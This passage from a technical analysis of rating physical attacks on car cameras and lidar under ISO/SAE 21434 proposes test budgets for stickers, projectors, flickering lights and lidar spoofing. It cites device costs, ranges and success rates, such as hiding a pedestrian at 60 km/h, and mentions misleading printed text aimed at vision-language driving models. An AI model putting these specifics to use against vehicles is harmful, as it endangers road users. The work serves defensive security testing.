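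| Deriving a key from the power consumption of an unprotected cipher | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) |
| Disturbing a software check with electromagnetic pulses | 27 (very low) | 11 (high) |

In the last row, the first attacker needs up to six months (17), expert skill (6) and specialised equipment (4). The follower needs the same equipment but only up to a week (1), and still needs expert skill because they must find the right position and timing of the pulse again on each target. Publication lowers the time score by 16 points, which moves the attack from the hardest grade to the easiest.

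Much of this drop comes from the 13-point jump after the first month. If an attack that takes up to a month totals 4 to 6 points, taking longer than a month lowers its rating from high to medium. With a total of 7 to 11, the rating falls to low, and with 12 or 13 it falls to very low.

The GRAPHITE reproduction shows how easily this could happen with a perception attack. Suppose two experts from different fields (8 points) repeat a published sticker attack with public information, their own car and ordinary equipment. If they finish within a month, the time adds 4 points, and the total of 12 makes the feasibility high. If they need five weeks, the time adds 17 points, and the total of 25 makes it very low. Hamon and Junklewitz's account is consistent with either rating because it doesn't report how long the work took. Anyone who repeats an attack for a TARA should record the hours it takes.

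The follower's effort also depends on exactly what has been published. The next table illustrates this for a sticker attack, again assuming public information, unlimited access to a car for practice and ordinary equipment.

| What the attacker can find | Time | Expertise | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on this type of attack | Up to 6 months (17) | Expert (6) | 23 | Low |
| A paper that describes the method | Up to 1 month (4) | Expert (6) | 10 | High |
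| Working code | Up to 1 week (1) | Proficient (3) | 4 | High |
| A pattern that works on this car | Up to 1 day (0) | Layman (0) | 0 | High |

The last three rows have the same rating but lead to very different tests. The layman prints one pattern, while the expert gets 720 hours of computing and ten rounds on the vehicle. Even TAF 1, the mildest target, covers attacks of up to 13 points, so a manufacturer that sets any target has to let the tester try what this expert could do. The second row is the least certain, because an expert who needs more than a month to understand the paper scores 23, the same as if nobody had published anything.

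In perception, whether a follower has to repeat the development work depends on the version of the network. Cars with the same camera and software run the same network, so a pattern that fools one should fool the others under similar conditions. A software update can change the network and make the pattern useless, and the follower then needs the skill and time to adapt it.

An update might also bring back an old weakness. Breier and Hou note that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, and that the earlier decision should be reopened when a new attack on the same family of components is published. For cameras, the manufacturer could collect published patterns and run all of them after each change to the network. Most will probably fail, as they did on the four commercial vehicles, but an attacker needs only a printout and a day to try each one.

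## What does window of opportunity mean when the attacker never touches the car?

A printed pattern has no effect until someone places it in a camera's view. ISO/SAE 21434 covers this step with the window of opportunity, a factor based on the attacker's access to the item. Its levels are unlimited (0 points), easy (1), moderate (4) and difficult (10). TTVMA's examples of these levels all concern access to the car or its electronics.

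Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign needs no such access, so an analyst can argue for any level. The window is unlimited if it refers to the sign, which stands on a public street day and night. It is easy if it refers to the car, which comes within range briefly, much as a Bluetooth phone does. An analyst might choose moderate based on the few minutes the attacker has unobserved at the site. The window is difficult if it refers to the camera, because the attacker never gets access to it.

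The choice can change the feasibility rating of a sticker attack. For an expert who works for up to a month with public information and ordinary equipment, the other four factors add up to 10. Adding the window score gives a total of 10 or 11 (high feasibility), 14 (medium) or 20 (low).

### Why analysts disagree about this factor

People who rate attacks on control units have similar trouble. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) describe the first months of using the standard at a company that supplies carmakers directly, and discuss how hard it is to rate feasibility realistically and consistently. According to Breier and Hou, the paper reports that the attack-potential approach gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality, and singles out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand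 very differently. The paper also proposes modified scales.

Such differences can arise with the sticker without anyone making a mistake, because a single level has to cover what the attacker must reach, how long they can stay and whether anyone notices. Two analysts can agree on all three and still disagree about which one decides the level. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025) also expect experts to rate the factors differently, and note that a numerical scoring system cannot address that uncertainty.

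The cost of a disagreement depends on where on the scale it occurs. The other four factors have 320 combinations of levels. Raising the window from unlimited to easy changes the grade for 34 of them, from easy to moderate for 91, and from moderate to difficult for 142. If one analyst chooses unlimited and another difficult, their grades differ in 183 cases, more than half. (These counts, like the next one, are calculated from the example scales and are not published figures.)

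Analysts need a clearer account of what they are rating more than they need different points, and spacing the points evenly would not solve the problem. HEAVENS, the automotive risk method that Röttgermann and colleagues compare with the attack-potential approach, gives the window 0, 1, 2 or 3 points and leaves out elapsed time. If their table is used to convert HEAVENS scores into the standard's grades, moving the window from unlimited to difficult still changes the grade for at least 62 of the 64 combinations of the remaining factors.

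### Why the score does not measure the attacker's strength

A high score for expertise or equipment means the attacker is capable, whereas a high score for the window of opportunity means the attacker has poor access. Breier and Hou illustrate this with the follower in their electromagnetic-pulse attack, who scores 11 points before the window is counted.

| Attacker | Access to the control unit | Window | Sum | Feasibility |
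|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | No time limit | 0 | 11 | High |
| Workshop | Hours to days, with permission | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Unauthorised third party | Minutes to hours | 10 | 21 | Low |

All three attackers have the same skill and pulse generator. The third party scores 10 only because this attack requires removing a control unit unnoticed. The window score therefore depends on how far the attacker's access falls short of what the attack needs. If an attack needs access only to a stop sign, the same third party may already have it.

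The owner's advantage also largely disappears. Owners can practise on their own car for as long as they like, but this gives them no better access to a junction where somebody else's car will pass. Practice and the roadside action have different windows, and the scale allows only one rating. Breier and Hou compare attack paths using the level required for the complete path, which for a perception attack is determined by the roadside step. If the analyst rated the unlimited access during practice instead, every attack that begins with buying a car would score 0, including one on a sign in a guarded tunnel.

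When several attackers can cause the same damage, Breier and Hou rate the window of opportunity for the one with the widest access. If a passer-by with a cardboard figure and a passenger in the next lane with a projector can both make the car brake, the rating uses the passer-by's window. The tester still has to try both attacks, because resisting one does not show that the car would resist the other.

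### Attacker positions on and beside the road

Before rating a hardware attack, Breier and Hou check whether an attacker can access the component, trigger the sensitive operation often enough or at a useful time, and observe or use the result. These conditions also fit road attacks well, since the attacker needs a place within the sensor's view and a passing car. To correct a failed attempt, the attacker also needs to see what the car did.

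The table applies these conditions to four positions. The suggested levels are an illustration based on TTVMA's descriptions.

| Position | What the attacker can reach | Must the attacker stay? | Can they correct a failure? | Suggested window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by who places an object | A sign or kerb, for a few minutes | No | Only by coming back | Easy (1) |
| Person who operates a device as cars pass | A line of sight to the road from a public spot | Yes, unless the device works by remote control | Yes, before the next car | Moderate (4) |
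| Occupant of a nearby vehicle | The target's field of view while both vehicles move | Yes | Yes, while they remain close | Moderate (4) |
| Person beside the parked target car | The camera lens or the windscreen in front of it | No | Not after the car has left | Moderate (4) |

The passer-by fits the easy level because the sign is readily available, the time is limited and the attacker doesn't go to the vehicle. The operator needs somewhere to stand with equipment while cars arrive, and staying longer gives people more time to notice. The occupant of a nearby vehicle has to find the target car and then stay in a suitable position in traffic.

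The person beside the parked car is the only one of the four who may touch the item. TTVMA gives the diagnostic port of an unlocked car as an example of a moderate window. The outside of a windscreen is easier to reach because the attacker can get to it even when the car is locked, but the driver may notice a film or sticker before setting off. On a public street, these two differences roughly cancel out, so the window is also moderate. In a locked garage, it would be rated difficult.

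None of these positions gives the attacker unlimited access. Someone who owns a billboard or a house beside the road does have it, much as a car owner has unlimited access to the car. That person can leave a projector running from a window every evening, with mains power and no need to hide from passers-by. A manufacturer that considers only strangers on the pavement would miss this attacker, whose window of opportunity adds no points.

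The attack path should also state whether the attacker wants any car or one particular car. A car of the right model will soon pass a sticker at a busy junction. To reach a particular person's car, the attacker has to know its route and may have to wait until the next morning for another attempt. Targeting one particular car could therefore justify a higher window score for the same sticker in the same place.

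### Seconds of exposure

For a test, the word "easy" has to become several separate limits. The first is how long each passing vehicle is exposed. If an attack works over a distance d and the vehicle approaches it at a relative speed v, the exposure is

t = d / v.

Morgulis and colleagues drove past their altered signs at 30 to 70 km/h. The next table includes those speeds and some cases with two moving vehicles, all under the assumption that the attack works over 50 metres.

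| Situation | Relative speed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Target passes a sign at 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 6.0 s |
| Target passes a sign at 70 km/h | 70 km/h | 2.6 s |
| Device in an oncoming car, both at 50 km/h | 100 km/h | 1.8 s |
| Device in a car that overtakes 10 km/h faster | 10 km/h | 18 s |
| Device in a car ahead at the same speed | 0 km/h | As long as both hold their speed |

Because a car may remember a sign once it has detected it, a longer exposure usually helps an attacker who wants a false detection and can hurt one who wants to hide a sign. At 30 frames per second, the sign appears in 180 frames at 30 km/h and in 77 frames at 70 km/h. If a pattern hides it in 99% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of hiding it throughout the approach is

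0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.16 at 30 km/h,

0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46 at 70 km/h.

Real frames resemble each other, so the actual difference may be smaller. But a tester who always chose the longest exposure, assuming that it favours the attacker, could miss the speed at which a hidden sign is most dangerous. The budget should give a range of speeds for the tester to search.

### Time on site, removal and attempts

Time on site runs from the attacker's arrival to their departure and includes unpacking, cleaning the sign and aligning the pattern. The budget should limit both the length and the number of visits, because someone with five minutes each night can correct mistakes from the night before. The weeks spent designing the pattern belong under elapsed time. One of Breier and Hou's review criteria is that each consideration should enter the rating only once, so the same minutes shouldn't count towards both elapsed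 time and window of opportunity.

A placed object keeps working after the attacker leaves, so the test needs a separate limit on its persistence, the time until someone removes it. Persistence depends partly on the design. A large, colourful sticker may fool the camera more reliably, but it will probably attract a complaint sooner than the grey patterns that Morgulis and colleagues made to resemble wear. The tester therefore shouldn't assume that the most conspicuous pattern would last as long as the least conspicuous one.

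The number of attempts depends on the traffic. Suppose 200 cars pass per hour and one in twenty is the model the attacker has prepared for. If a sticker stays up for 24 hours, 4,800 cars pass it, including 240 of the right model. If someone operates a projector for 15 minutes, 50 cars pass, including two or three of the right model. A particular commuter's car may pass the sticker twice.

If the sticker works in 5% of passes and the passes are independent, the chance of at least one success is

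1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10 for the commuter's car,

and practically 1 for the 240 cars. (How much harm follows when one object affects many vehicles is a separate matter.) The attacker's minutes on site are the same in both cases, which is why time on site cannot stand for the whole window.

What the tester may do between passes depends on whether the attacker stays at the site. In a test of the passer-by, the tester should attach the sticker before the first run and not move it afterwards, because shifting it a few centimetres after each failure would use information this attacker doesn't have. In a test of the projector operator, the tester may correct the aim after each car, as long as the total number of passes stays within the limit. A remote-controlled projector with a camera lets an attacker visit briefly and still correct the aim later, so the budget needs to mention such devices.

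### What limits might each level allow?

The next table combines these quantities under the same traffic assumption. The durations are placeholders to show the form of a budget, not measurements.

| Window | Example | Time per visit | Object or device stays active | Passes by the right model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (0) | Owner of a house or billboard beside the road | No limit | Whole test | No limit |
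| Easy (1) | Passer-by at a street sign | 5 minutes | 24 hours | 240 |
| Moderate (4) | Operator on the pavement | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 or 3 |
| Difficult (10) | Intruder who alters a sign in a guarded tunnel | 2 minutes | 1 hour | 10 |

The intruder in the tunnel gets more passes than the operator on the pavement, even though the intruder's window is rated as more difficult. The intruder has trouble reaching the sign, but the object then works unattended, while the operator can reach the site easily but has to stay there. A single score can't rank these two attackers correctly for every quantity, so the tester needs the attacker's position as well as the rating level.

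The durations Breier and Hou give for their profiles, such as "minutes to hours" for an unauthorised third party, concern access to a control unit and are too broad for this purpose. Better values could come from existing records. A road authority knows how often it inspects its signs and how quickly it responds to reports of damage. Traffic counts give the number of cars per hour, and registration data give the share of a given model. The laboratory can measure time on site by timing several people as they mount a sticker on a sign on private ground.

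The window also limits the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge and equipment, because the points for all five factors are added together. TAF 2 covers attacks of up to 19 points, which leaves the owner of the house 19 for the other four factors, the passer-by 18, the operator 15 and the intruder in the tunnel 9. An expert who takes up to a month and uses specialised equipment scores 14 points on those factors, which is within the limit on the pavement but not in the tunnel.

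An inflated window score weakens the test. Suppose the analyst rates the passer-by's window as difficult because the passer-by can't reach the camera. The remaining allowance falls from 18 to 9 points, so the test no longer covers an expert with a month. The tester would then try only weaker patterns on the sign, even though anyone can reach it.

### Could a simulation replace the analyst's judgment?

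Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *WOLVES*, proposed estimating the window of opportunity by simulation. They note that assessments of connected vehicles usually rely on subjective expert opinion and that historical incident data is not readily available. According to Breier and Hou, they also found that the window parameter doesn't distinguish remote attacks from physical ones.

The case study has one attacker and one target, connected by Bluetooth, in two scenarios on different UK motorways. The framework uses Bayesian estimation, which combines prior and likelihood information, to estimate the probability of a successful attack on a given technology. Kamtam and colleagues describe the framework as their main result and, to their knowledge, the first simulation-based TARA framework for quantifying this factor. Parts of the approach could be useful for cameras and lidar, although the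 case study provides no evidence about them.

Bluetooth has a short range, so the time available to the attacker depends on how the two vehicles move relative to each other. This also applies to a passenger who aims a projector or laser at a nearby car. To adapt the simulation, an engineer would replace the radio range with the area from which the device can affect the sensor. The model would also need the sensor's viewing angle, the lighting and other traffic, because a lorry can completely block a beam of light but may only weaken a radio signal. A simulation is less useful for a sticker on a fixed sign, because an engineer can mostly work out the window of opportunity from the distance at which the sticker works, the car's speed and a traffic count.

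A tester would also want a different output. The probability of a successful attack combines the chance of getting a suitable exposure with the chance that the exposure has an effect:

P(success) = P(exposure) × P(effect | exposure).

If an attacker gets a clear view for at least three seconds in 40% of encounters, and the attack works in 10% of those, the overall success rate is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Only the 40% describes the window, since the 10% describes the car's robustness, which the test is supposed to measure. Using the combined value to set the budget would be as circular as using Ghosh's robustness factor.

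The simulation should therefore report how many seconds of exposure the attacker gets in each encounter. The tester could set the limit at the duration that only 5% of encounters exceed, then test on the track what the device does in that time. A motorway limit would not suit a junction, where a car waiting at a red light may stand in front of a projector for half a minute.

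## What physical limits follow from the equipment rating?

Whether a car detects a projected pedestrian depends largely on how bright the projector is. Equipment is the only one of the five factors in the attack-potential approach that concerns the attacker's devices. Its levels describe how hard a device is to obtain, so a tester can use them to determine which projectors an attacker could have, but not to set a limit on how much light reaches the road.

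### What the four levels mean for posters and lasers

Equipment scores 0 points if it is readily available (standard), 4 if an attacker can obtain it without undue effort (specialised), 7 if it is made to order, controlled or very expensive (bespoke), and 9 if the attack needs multiple bespoke devices. None of the definitions includes a price or a delivery time.

A poster from a print shop should score 0 for equipment, even though a literal reading of "made to order" would make it bespoke because the shop prints it to the customer's design. The equipment here is the printer, which anyone can use for the price of a print. An expert may have spent weeks on the pattern, but that effort already counts under elapsed time and expertise.

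Home-built devices are harder to rate. If an attacker assembles a laser device from parts that electronics distributors sell to anyone, specialised is the better rating, because each part is available without undue effort. Nobody sells the finished device, which suggests bespoke, but the skill and time needed to assemble it are already scored separately.

Methods for rating chip attacks also differ on which equipment level to assign. ThreatSurf, an automated method for assessing a vehicle's attack surface, rates the equipment for extracting firmware through a hardware attack as bespoke. Breier and Hou rate oscilloscopes and electromagnetic pulse generators as specialised, since ISO/IEC 18045 gives power-analysis tools as an example of that level. They also cite prices, which start at a few hundred dollars for pulse equipment and tens of dollars for equipment that disturbs a chip's supply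 voltage.

Specialised and bespoke equipment are only 3 points apart, but moving from specialised to bespoke changes the feasibility grade for 87 of the 320 combinations of the other factors. This count comes from the example scales and is not a published figure.

### Printed stickers, posters and text

Many published attacks on cameras need only ordinary tools. Chi, Msahli and colleagues reviewed more than 50 physical attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (2024), assuming an attacker who changes the scene by common methods, such as placing objects, pasting paper or arranging lighting.

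It also matters whether the attacker can afford the same sensor model or even the same vehicle. An analyst who counted the car as equipment could call it "very expensive" and add 7 points to nearly every attack that involves practice. It makes more sense to count the car under access, since every owner of that model already has one.

Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe several printed attacks in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. In one, a poster that blends into the road surface makes camera-based detectors report an object that isn't there. In another, a patch on a car's bonnet hides the car from a detector. A third uses retroreflective patches that look harmless by day but cause a sign to be misread when headlights hit them at night.

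The printed signs that Morgulis and colleagues selected fooled a real car far more often than most academic attacks later fooled other commercial cars. The researchers in both studies could print their signs with standard equipment, so the equipment rating does not explain the difference in results.

The rating doesn't limit the size of a sticker either. A stop sign 90 cm wide has an area of about 0.67 m², and an A4 sheet has an area of 0.062 m². Eleven sheets from a household printer match the sign's area, although the attacker would need a few more to cover the edges. A print shop can supply the same area in one piece, and the equipment score is still 0 points.

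The tester therefore has to limit the area separately. Time on site gives some guidance, because eleven sheets take longer to align than one, but a large sticker may take hardly any longer than a small one. The people who write the test have to decide how much of a sign an attacker may cover before the test stops being realistic.

Print quality also matters. Chi and colleagues list colour loss in printing, wrong placement, and changes in lighting and viewing angle among the reasons attacks fail in the physical world. The test record should therefore include the measured colours of the finished sticker as well as the file sent to the printer.

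Area is a less suitable limit for attacks that use words. A driving model that combines vision and language may read text in the scene, so an attacker could print a misleading instruction on a board. This attack also requires only a printer, but its success probably depends more on wording and letter height than on area. The budget should therefore limit letter height and reading distance, and the tester should be allowed to try different wordings.

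### Projectors, mirrors and lights aimed at a camera

Gupta and Passerone also describe attacks that use electronic displays to show fake pedestrians, vehicles or speed limits, causing cars to brake or exceed the limit. A home projector or television is standard equipment. In another of their examples, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign so that the recognition system read 80 km/h. The mirror is also standard equipment and costs very little, and the sun provides more light than a home projector.

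For a projector, even the light output on the packaging isn't enough to set a limit. If all of its light lands within the image, the average illuminance is

E = Φ / A,

where Φ is the light output in lumens and A the area of the image in square metres. A 3,000-lumen projector with an image of 3 m² adds 1,000 lux. Under street lighting of about 10 lux, this is a hundred times the existing light. On an overcast day with about 10,000 lux, it is a tenth. The contrast differs by a factor of 1,000, even though the attacker has the same projector and scores the same 0 points.

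The physical limits for a projector attack should specify the image size, the light added to the road surface and the ambient light. The tester can measure both light levels with a light meter before each series of runs. Since attackers can wait until dark, the darkest permitted conditions matter more than the average ones.

A light aimed straight at the camera needs a different measurement. Gupta and Passerone give the example of GhostStripe, an attack that uses light-emitting diodes to make a camera misread traffic signs. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a rapidly flickering light can leave stripes across the image that people at the roadside don't see.

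Here the limit should apply to the light that reaches the lens, because a limit at the source would let different amounts through at different distances. For a small source that spreads its light widely, the light received falls with the square of the distance, so a car 10 metres away receives 25 times as much as one 50 metres away. The budget also has to specify whether the attacker may match the flicker to the camera, because a steady light of the same brightness wouldn't produce the stripes.

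The diodes may be standard equipment, but a device that controls their flicker precisely could be standard or specialised. An analyst should check whether a ready-made controller is for sale before adding the 4 points for specialised equipment.

### Lidar spoofing at 60 km/h

Lidar spoofing devices have the best-documented costs and effects. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside device that finds a moving car's lidar, tracks it and sends laser pulses into it. The researchers tested it from up to 110 metres away on a car driving at up to 60 km/h. In the eight earlier physical studies the paper uses for comparison, the maximum speed was 5 km/h and the maximum distance was 15 metres.

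Sato and colleagues put the cost of the device at $2,300, all for off-the-shelf parts. They also used laboratory instruments and a laptop, together worth $11,400. The most expensive instrument cost $6,700, but they estimate that hardware for $200 to $400 could replace it with some engineering effort. The total would then fall from $13,700 to a little over $7,000.

The device can remove a real object from the lidar data or add a false one. The table shows the results at 60 km/h. The false points come from a separate experiment with an older lidar, in which the device created a false wall in front of the car.

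| Distance from car to pedestrian or false wall | Attack success in hiding the pedestrian | Pedestrian's lidar points removed | False points in the wall, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 85% | 87% | 410 |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 93% | 676 |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 97% | 1,016 |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 897 |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 100% | 623 |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 100% | 248 |

Sato and colleagues give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres, excluding reaction time, so hiding a pedestrian until the vehicle is 20 metres away is enough to be dangerous. They found that the attack had to remove about 95% of the pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely. The wall had the most points at 20 to 30 metres and a quarter as many at 50 to 60 metres. A laboratory that tested the wall at a single distance could easily miss the most dangerous distance.

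The evidence is weaker for a second lidar, whose pulses carry a fingerprint that helps it reject foreign signals. Sato and colleagues developed another attack for it, which succeeded in 100% of cases at 40 to 50 metres and 50% at 20 to 30 metres. But even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. If success means only that the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack had no visible effect at this distance. Testers should therefore repeat the same approaches with the attack device switched off and report both results.

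In these high-speed tests, a person drove the car and the pedestrian stood 2 metres outside the lane. Sato and colleagues tested a software-driven car only at low speed. At 5 km/h it drove into an inflatable mock car that the device had hidden, and at 15 km/h it stopped in front of a wall that didn't exist. The low-speed tests show that the false data can affect braking, but not how the same software would react at 60 km/h.

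The figures also do not apply to every lidar. Newer models randomize the timing of their pulses, which defeats the method used to create the wall. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have further defences.

### Interference from the next car, and the choice of location

Attacks on lidar can use electromagnetic interference instead of a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports tests in which the attacker held an antenna in one car and pointed it at a lidar on another. The success rate in hiding objects was 83.5% (167 of 200) within 4 metres, while the angle between the cars kept changing. For safety, the target car drove at less than 10 km/h.

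This equipment is probably specialised, like the pulse generators that Breier and Hou rate. A roadside laser and an antenna in the next lane could therefore both score 4 points, although the laser worked at more than 100 metres and the antenna at 4 metres. The antenna is easier to aim, so ranking tools only by range would underrate it.

An attacker can also do more harm with the same device by choosing where to use it. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) examines lidar spoofing against localisation, the function that works out the vehicle's position on a map. The attack uses a score to find places where false lidar points do the most harm. In experiments with real ground vehicles, it produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three localisation algorithms tested. Moving the equipment to a better place does not raise the equipment rating, so the limits set for this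 attack have to let the tester search for a good location.

### How the class of a device changes the test

Suppose an expert (6 points) repeats the published lidar attack within a month (4), using public information (0) and standing at the roadside, which is a moderate window of opportunity (4). These four factors total 14 points. The equipment score then determines whether the attack belongs in the test.

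| Class of the lidar device | Sum | Feasibility | Covered by TAF 2 (up to 19 points)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (0) | 14 | Medium | Yes |
| Specialised (4) | 18 | Medium | Yes |
| Bespoke (7) | 21 | Low | No |

A manufacturer that rates the home-built device as bespoke could therefore leave it out of a TAF 2 test, even though the laser would be just as effective against the car. A rating of specialised is easier to defend, given the parts list and prices that Sato and colleagues publish.

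The total would fall much further if somebody sold the finished device. A layman could then use it within a day, so time and expertise would each score 0. With 4 points for window of opportunity and 4 for equipment, the total would be 8, which makes the feasibility high. Once the device counted as standard equipment, the total would be 4. Most of the drop from 18 comes from the expertise and time that the buyer no longer needs, so anyone who tracks a tool's class should also record whether it is available ready to use.

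Replacing the expensive laboratory instrument saves more than $6,000 but requires extra engineering, so a lower equipment score may come with more points for time. An analyst who combined the equipment score of one version with the time score of another would be rating a device that nobody has built.

### Why the score says little about physical effect

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) describes an attack in which an attacker willing to be detected can choose a stronger setting and displace the vehicle further, by as much as 4.60 metres in one reported case. The paper proposes adding a factor to the risk formula for how well the attack evades detection, and states that this factor is not part of the standard.

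The lidar experiments by Sato and colleagues contain a similar case. With one laser beam, their device removed 63% of the pedestrian's points at 20 to 30 metres. With two, it removed 97%, which is above the level needed to fool the detector. The second beam adds about $540 by their price list. Both versions would be rated as specialised equipment, yet a car could pass a test against the one-beam version and fail against the two-beam version.

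Extra copies of a device also add no points to the equipment rating. Sato and colleagues say that using several of their devices to attack several lidars at once would not be technically difficult. Under the standard's wording, these devices would not count as multiple bespoke equipment, because that level requires different devices for different steps. A budget should therefore specify the number of devices as well as their class.

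### A dated catalogue of permitted tools

A limit could be a catalogue of the tools allowed at each equipment level, with a date and measured values for each tool. The date matters because prices fall and new devices appear while cars stay on the road for years. In the standard's introduction, ISO/SAE (2021) states the aim that engineering keep up with "evolving attack methods".

IT security provides some basis for such a list. The Common Criteria are an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, and their evaluation method, *CEM:2022* (2022), corresponds to ISO/IEC 18045. It has evaluators act as an attacker with a stated attack potential. It also lets the bodies that oversee evaluations specify acceptable means for the evaluator's vulnerability analysis. A tool catalogue for vehicles would specify such means for cameras and lidar.

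The measured values should describe what arrives at the sensor or the road surface. For lidar, *Navigating Threats* (2024) lists the number of false points an attacker can inject, control over their distance, pattern and shape, and whether the attack works on a moving vehicle. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, adds how continuous and intense an attack has to be. It associates high continuity with hiding an object and high intensity with slowing the lidar's processing. A catalogue entry should therefore also include how long the device can keep up its effect. If the device has to hide the pedestrian while the vehicle approaches from 70 to 20 metres away at 60 km/h, it has to work for 3 seconds, or about 30 scans at ten scans per second.

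The next table sketches such a catalogue. The classes are suggestions for October 2026, not published ratings.

| Tool | Class | Quantities to limit | Evidence so far | For a standards body to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer, paper, vinyl and tape | Standard | Printed area, colour accuracy, letter height for text | Road tests at 30–70 km/h | Largest area, or largest share of a sign |
| Home projector or screen | Standard | Image size, added light, ambient light | Demonstrations with fake pedestrians and signs | Light output of a typical home projector, darkest permitted road |
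| Flickering light aimed at a camera | Standard or specialised | Light at the lens, whether the flicker may match the camera | Demonstrations with misread signs | Highest light level, shortest distance |
| Lidar spoofing device | Specialised | False points, share of real points removed, duration, distance, number of devices | About 1,000 false points; at least 96% success in hiding a pedestrian down to 20 m at 60 km/h | Reference lidar, number of devices |
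| Electromagnetic interference with lidar | Specialised | Field strength at the sensor, distance | 83.5% success within 4 m, below 10 km/h | Highest field strength, shortest distance |

The published values come from devices that researchers happened to build, so they are only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve with each class of equipment. The lidar rows could start with the measured values, but the limits for area and light would depend much more on judgment.

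The body that writes the catalogue would also have to define "very expensive". iBeta's price limits for biometric artefacts, $30 and $300, are easy to check but would exclude the lidar device, whose parts alone cost $2,300. For an attack that could kill someone, the price limit for specialised equipment should be high enough to include that device.

The laboratory should count false points on a named reference lidar, not on the lidar of the car under test. A car lidar that resisted spoofing would record few false points, so the catalogue would seem to require a weaker attack. The laboratory can calibrate the spoofing device on the reference lidar and then use it at the same setting on the car. If the car's lidar works so differently that the setting is meaningless, the tester may adapt the device within the limits for time and expertise.

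The listed values must serve as targets as well as limits. Otherwise, a laboratory could use a weak projector and truthfully report that it stayed within the limits. Before the first run, the tester should show that the device reaches the permitted level at the car's position, and should do some runs at that level. Laser safety rules may prevent this while people are nearby. Attackers may ignore those rules, so the laboratory should then use an empty track or test the sensor on its own.

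A fixed list can also leave gaps, as the burglary standards do with lock picking. The catalogue should therefore set a minimum selection of tools and let testers add any other device of the same class. For example, a list of light sources might omit mirrors, but testers could still use one because it is standard equipment.

The standards body could review the catalogue every year, and sooner if a device that attackers previously had to build goes on sale. Each test report should name the edition used. When a tool moves to a lower class, the manufacturer can recalculate the sums for the attacks it had left out because of the equipment score. In the lidar example, a change from bespoke to specialised lowers the sum from 21 to 18 and brings the attack within the range that TAF 2 covers. The earlier test result remains correct for the tools it included, but it no longer shows that the car meets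 the target.

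## What do the five factors leave out?

The five factors describe what an attacker needs. They don't record how often the attack works, and a car can misread a stickered stop sign on one approach and obey it on the next. They also leave out what the car does after misreading the sign, who notices, and how many cars pass. The analyst can account for most of this elsewhere in the TARA, but has to do so deliberately.

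### An attack that works only sometimes

The attack-potential approach rates the effort needed to carry out an attack, on the assumption that the attack then works. This is reasonable for a chip, because an attacker with a spare unit can keep trying. With a sticker, the effort depends on the success rate the attacker wants. It might take an afternoon to make a pattern that fools the car on one pass in twenty, but months to make one that works on nineteen.

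The best defense of the standard is that the analyst can write the success rate into the attack path. For example, "the car misses the stop sign" becomes "the car misses the stop sign on at least 10% of passes, in daylight, at 30 to 50 km/h". The analyst then rates the effort that version requires, and the test uses the same percentage as its pass criterion.

Published success rates are a poor guide to this effort. Wang and colleagues tested attacks on four commercial cars. Of the attacks they tested, the one with the highest published transfer rate (89.8%) had no effect on any car. Another, with a published rate of 18.9%, hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs.

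Three runs are also too few to estimate any single attack's success rate precisely. After three successes, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above 37%, and after three failures only that it is below 63%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not calculate statistical significance for individual combinations and lacked the resources to run each one 30 or more times. For safety, they drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) on a sunny rooftop car park. Their 28 failed combinations are good evidence that such attacks rarely transfer, but a manufacturer can't cite any one of them as proof that its car resists that attack.

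The threshold should also reflect the number of cars that pass. In the earlier traffic example, 240 cars of the right model pass a sticker in a day. To keep the chance that any of them misses the sign at 5% or less, the success rate p per pass must satisfy

1 − (1 − p)²⁴⁰ ≤ 0.05, which gives p ≤ 0.0002,

or about one pass in 4,700. If the passes are independent, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 14,000 passes without a single success. At five minutes each, that is nearly 1,200 hours of driving for one sticker. Most manufacturers will choose a looser threshold, and they should publish it with the rating, because "low feasibility" at 10% is a much weaker claim than "low feasibility" at 0.02%.

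The percentage must refer to passes, not video frames, because many cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. When Wang and colleagues included this memory, some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even though the attacker knew the network's parameters.

### A wrong detection without a wrong manoeuvre

A missed stop sign is dangerous only if the car then fails to stop, and few studies have tested that. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 53 papers, most published between 2017 and 2021. Of the 63 attacks and defences they list, 16 (25.4%) had been tested on a whole driving system, in simulation or on a real vehicle. For camera object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. By comparison, every drone attack study they counted had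 tested the whole system.

A newer review, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), found more such work, though still not much. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues selected 21 papers on attacks that make the whole vehicle fail. They narrowed 9,748 search results to 1,125 by place of publication, then followed references to find others. Because the papers were selected this way, the count doesn't show what share of all attack research they represent, and comparing it with the earlier review's count doesn't show a trend.

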